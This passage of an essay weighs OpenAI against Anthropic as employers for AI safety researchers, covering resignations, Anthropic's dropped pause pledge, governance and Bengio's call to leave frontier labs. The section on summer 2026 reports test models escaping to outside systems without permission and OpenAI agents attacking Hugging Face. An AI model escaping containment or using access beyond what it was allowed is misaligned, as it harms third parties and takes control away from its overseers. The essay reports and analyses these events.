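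Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider large changes. His account bears on the argument that safety-minded people should join a flawed company to improve it, because he could rarely even try despite having a senior role and direct responsibility for the company's public safety reports. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside. His essay also discusses AI companies in general, so it offers more evidence against OpenAI's record than in favour of Anthropic's.

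ifanr reported that some readers thought the essay was the best of its kind because Robinson treated safety as a practical subject with an existing body of knowledge. Others asked that anyone who resigns from an AI company over conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That is a fair request, as it was in 2024. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone.

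### Where people went and the comparison with 2024

Andrea Vallone, who joined Leike's team at Anthropic in January 2026, is that year's clearest case of a move there from OpenAI's safety staff. TechCrunch treated her move as part of a continuing flow of alignment researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic. The next employers of Heidecke, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers are not confirmed, so it is not yet clear whether Anthropic gained researchers from the departures of late 2026 as it did from those of 2024.

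Wang herself drew a connection to earlier events, writing that "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances," though she did not name anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner is an obvious precedent, since OpenAI reportedly fired him in April 2024 for leaking. Commentators also came to compare later trouble on OpenAI's safety staff with the events of 2024. Stan and Intelligibberish both described the 2026 reorganisations as part of a series of team closures and departures, and Intelligibberish named Sutskever and Leike.

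This habit can mislead, because people who expect a pattern tend to fit small reorganisations like the Mission Alignment closure into it along with serious disputes. But it is also a consequence of OpenAI's damaged reputation. A company with a clean record might have persuaded people that it had good reasons for firing three safety researchers and could not discuss them, but OpenAI was asking for that trust from people who remembered that its chief executive had signed documents he later said he did not know about.

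There is much less public evidence about job candidates. None of the accounts of the October firings mentions anyone who turned down a job at OpenAI because of the firings or the 2024 departures. The three researchers were worried mainly about colleagues still at the company, whom they described as afraid to speak.

### What employees' donations suggest

Political donations are indirect evidence of the views of employees who stayed at OpenAI. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, published that August by the local news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) compared donations by staff at the two companies. They focused on Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported the right of US states to pass AI safety laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted Bores to lose his June primary, but the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of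 thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's employees and executives supported the same side.

The donations suggest that some OpenAI employees disagreed with its president about regulation strongly enough to spend their own money opposing him. Their views on this point were closer to those of Anthropic's leaders. A safety-minded candidate could therefore expect to find like-minded colleagues at OpenAI. Whether such colleagues remained had been one of the main doubts after the many departures of 2024.

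The sample limits what can be concluded from this analysis. The top donors are the employees with the most money to give and the strongest political interests, and there may be few of them. US law caps how much a person can give to a candidate but not to independent groups that support one, so a few rich employees could supply most of a large total. Foreign staff without permanent residence cannot legally donate. The analysis also does not separate safety researchers from other employees.

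The donations also don't measure trust in OpenAI. An employee might support state safety laws because she thinks her managers will cut corners without them, or because she thinks her managers are careful and wants less careful competitors held to the same standard. She could stay at the company with either belief, but only the first would be a reason to warn a friend against joining.

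## Whether Anthropic kept its advantage in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic could have lost its advantage with job candidates who cared about alignment even if OpenAI never recovered. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic grew much richer, dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, and lost several researchers who warned the public as they left. But it still attracted people who took catastrophic risk seriously, and one of them explained his choice at unusual length.

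### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

On 3 November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

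He thought this might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he wasn't confident. The task was partly philosophical, which suited his background. He had also written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how they worked.

Carlsmith himself raised the serious objection to the job that most of the risk may come from systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions will help little. For example, writing a rule against taking over the world is much easier than building a system that obeys it. He gave this argument some weight, but replied that a model could also cause a disaster by following badly chosen instructions, and that in cases that matter it might be unclear whether a model is obeying.

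OpenAI's record played little visible part in his decision. He did not name the company, and wrote only that he felt "more comfortable" joining Anthropic than he would "some of its competitors", because he thought better of its attitudes towards safety. The events of 2024 may have shaped that view, but he mostly described what drew him to the particular job. Personal ties may have helped too, since Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, also moved to Anthropic in 2025.

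He had much graver doubts than most new employees. He thought this technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic had "a serious chance" of playing an important role in that. He believed nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A frontier lab can set an example for other companies, study the most capable models and warn of danger with some authority. He also felt worse when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, though he admitted that this comparison could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would have been doing something else, perhaps something useful. He accepted Mark Xu's earlier complaint that Anthropic was taking too much of the field's talent, and said he was "biting the bullet" on adding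 to the problem.

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. The company would have to approve anything specifically about his work there, but he could publish his other views on AI as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. Miles Brundage had left OpenAI a year earlier partly over limits on publishing, so these terms could matter to a researcher choosing between the two companies. Carlsmith said that if the terms didn't work in practice, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

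One reader said his post fully justified not working at Anthropic and accused him of straining to make a case for taking the job. The reader wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead. The comment drew 16 votes of disagreement and three of agreement, so most voters rejected at least its tone.

### The promise to halt development

In 2024, 80,000 Hours gave Anthropic credit for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment to match safeguards to each model's danger. Carlsmith mentioned two complaints about Anthropic's handling of the policy. One was that it had not defined certain warning-sign tests by the time it trained models that needed its third level of safeguards. The other was that it had narrowed its security rules at that level to exclude theft of model weights by employees with access to them. He had not studied either change in detail and thought both might have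 been reasonable. More broadly, he argued that a company can weaken a voluntary policy while following its own amendment procedure, and that this becomes more likely as competition intensifies.

Three months later Anthropic made a much larger change. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

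The argument for racing depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals and how much its presence makes them hurry. As an invented example, suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if Anthropic builds the first superintelligent system and 20% if a rival does. If Anthropic races, it has a 40% chance of being first, and the overall risk is 16%. If it pauses, a rival will be first and the risk is 20%, so racing looks better by four percentage points. But Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and if that adds more than four points to the overall risk, pausing would have been safer. If Anthropic is only slightly more careful than its rivals, with a risk of 18% instead of 10%, the benefit of racing falls to less than one point.

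The argument therefore works only if Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, which is what a candidate is trying to find out. Any lab that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument.

Anthropic gave a reason for dropping its pledge, whereas OpenAI insisted that its compute pledge had always covered safety work across the company. Anthropic was more candid, but neither company gave researchers a promise that would hold under commercial pressure. Before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Carlsmith wrote that a time might come when the company should leave the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

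### Governance and growth

Some early investors in Anthropic got the impression that it had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did push the frontier. Carlsmith thought that breaking such a commitment would count against the company, but he distinguished this from giving up a sincere intention. Anthropic had held back in the past at some disadvantage to itself, which suggested to him that its reluctance was genuine. The distinction matters for judging the founders' honesty, but it matters less to an employee who joined because she thought Anthropic would hold back, since the company she expected to work for has changed either way.

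Critics also argue that Anthropic's governance is too weak to hold its leaders to their intentions. One reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei if he took the company out of the race. According to the discussion there, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, so investors could not fire him by themselves. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust and then the board.

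Conversely, other critics worry that the trust could not restrain Amodei. Anthropic's agreement with its investors is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm what the trust's directors could do against him. Even clear powers might not be enough, since OpenAI's board had an undisputed right to dismiss its chief executive when it did so in November 2023, yet he was back within five days.

Commercial pressure on Anthropic has grown. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock-market listing, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. She also reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. The executives are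 less reassuring about the exceptions, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong.

Anthropic has also said it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Amodei and more than 1,000 other people in the industry signed a July 2026 petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he had also differed from the rest of the industry by calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. These positions are consistent with Anthropic's argument that it cannot safely slow down alone, but they require little of the company until a government acts.

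In the summer of 2026, as Huamani reported, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models being tested had escaped and reached outside computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Anthropic's incidents were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher, thought this was partly luck. In October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models had posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July, but mainly because their capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

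### How much of each lab's published research is about safety

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a study posted on LessWrong, Lennart Finke tried to check Anthropic's reputation against its published work. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

He gave each item's title to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the probability of safety to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety items had changed over time.

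Anthropic's share of safety research showed a "very robust downwards trend", while OpenAI's rose. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that people who judged the two only by their current output might rank them equally.

The results don't support that conclusion well, and Finke described the link between his measure and what he wanted to know as dubious. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not included. Another objected that frontier labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, so nobody can calculate from public work what fraction of the effort on those models goes to safety. DeepMind's share looks low partly because it publishes a lot of ordinary science.

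A lab's share of safety posts can also fall while its safety output grows. Suppose a lab publishes ten safety posts and five others in one year, then 12 safety posts and 15 others in the next. Its safety output rises by 20%, but the share drops from 67% to 44%. If the lab also published ten safety posts that second year on another website, which the count left out, the true share is 59%. Finke accepted that something like this might have happened at Anthropic, whose product teams may just have started publishing more.

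OpenAI's numbers are also small. It averaged about six posts a year, so reclassifying one title could change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Titles also don't show how many people worked on a project, for how long, or with how many chips. OpenAI's publication count could have looked healthy in December 2023, when the Superalignment team released its work on weak-to-strong generalisation but was failing to get the compute it requested.

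### The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving. In his most critical lines, which Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that it was hard to let "our values govern our actions" and that he had seen this in himself, in society and within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

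Anthropic thanked Sharma for his research and said he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards, according to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*. This correction was useful because readers could easily mistake one research team for the whole safety effort, but it did not address the pressures he described. His letter was also of little use to job candidates, because he gave no example of a decision in which Anthropic had put something else ahead of its values.

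Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so he was helping to make models more capable, not doing alignment research. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, who interviewed him, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon had moved because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. That reputation could therefore still attract someone from OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

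Coxon still saw a difference between the two companies when he left. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and he thought Anthropic's staff sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead. He believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, so he left the industry.

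Coxon's complaint differed from the ones people made about OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI had refused Leike resources, and Kokotajlo and Saunders had lost trust in the company's honesty. Coxon accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought good intentions were not enough. A candidate who agreed with him would have no reason to choose OpenAI instead.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, but two of its senior researchers commented. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from current models low. Samuel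 Marks, who leads another of its research teams, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than it may sound. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. Candidates learned more from Hubinger's admission about the plan, because he was in a position to know whether Anthropic had one.

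The replies also offer some evidence in Anthropic's favour. As the company prepared to sell shares, two managers publicly agreed with a colleague who had just accused it of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Hubinger's post was neither a leak nor the complaint of a disgruntled former employee. A few weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information. The cases differ, since Hubinger and Marks gave opinions and OpenAI accused its employees of misusing information, but a candidate who wanted to speak freely could reasonably find Anthropic's example encouraging.

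Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the size of the public reaction is a poor guide to how much worse Anthropic had become. Fortune (2026) attributed part of the difference from earlier resignations to timing. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, much of the public saw the turmoil as an internal corporate matter. By the spring of 2026, most Americans opposed new data centres and were readier to listen to a warning about AI.

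### Yoshua Bengio's appeal to leave the labs

Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He doubted that governments would find the will to slow AI down while only the companies could see what was happening at the frontier. He argued that independent assessors could make the dangers visible and change the companies' incentives. He had worked under Hubinger and did not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith.

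Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, took the argument further in an open letter on 8 October to researchers he had trained or whose training had drawn on his work (Bengio, 2026). He told those who truly prioritised safety that it was time to leave frontier AI companies. He wrote that he had ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and that he feared the researchers were now making the same mistake.

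He argued that safety teams at companies in the race were not slowing it enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's claim that it had to develop the technology first because no one else would use it morally, and he did not expect adequate regulation in time. He also quoted Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among staff who had accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

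Bengio conceded that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also had a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded and ran in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

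Carlsmith had answered much of this case a year earlier. He agreed that the world needed to restrain AI development, but argued that a pause only provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make frontier systems safe. He also thought people inside the companies could help bring about restraint, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger or getting their employer to support regulation. In an older forum exchange, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, one participant agreed that researchers with better options should avoid purely ceremonial safety jobs, but saw no good reason to assume that safety work at big companies was ceremonial.

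Another problem with an appeal aimed at people who prioritise safety is that, if they are the ones who leave, the companies lose safety researchers and keep the people who make models more powerful. Benton described colleagues who stayed because they expected less conscientious people to replace them. Bengio can reply that safety work at a lab speeds up the race by making products easier to release. His argument is strong for someone like Coxon, who was training more capable models, but much weaker for someone who investigates dangerous behaviour and publishes the results.

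The alternatives also have limits. The money committed to LawZero is little more than Anthropic's daily revenue, as estimated by the DoNews column, and critics of LawZero's approach doubt that it can keep up with frontier AI. METR needs far less money, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and internal records. An outside assessor can publish conclusions that an employee might not, but only about what a company has agreed to show.

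### Which jobs candidates now compare

In 2024, the argument over OpenAI was mostly about which frontier lab deserved safety researchers' help, but by the autumn of 2026 some of the most prominent advice was about whether to help any of them. Bengio told people to leave all the frontier labs. By November, 80,000 Hours was using its Anthropic listings to warn readers about frontier companies in general.

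This hurts Anthropic more than OpenAI in one respect. The candidates who take catastrophic risk most seriously are the most likely to listen to Bengio, and they are also the most attracted by Anthropic's reputation. An engineer who joins OpenAI for the pay or the products has less reason to care what Bengio thinks.

There is no good evidence yet that many candidates have followed this advice. Zeki's figures showed Anthropic still gaining far more technical staff than it lost, but they predate that autumn's warnings and do not separate safety researchers from other staff. Benton chose an outside evaluator and Coxon left the industry, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

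Candidates who want access to the most capable models still need to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, although those who rule out all frontier labs do not. Carlsmith weighed Anthropic against nonprofits, governments and other AI companies, and still felt better about it than about some of its rivals. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 because he thought it was safer, but four months later he decided it was not safe enough.
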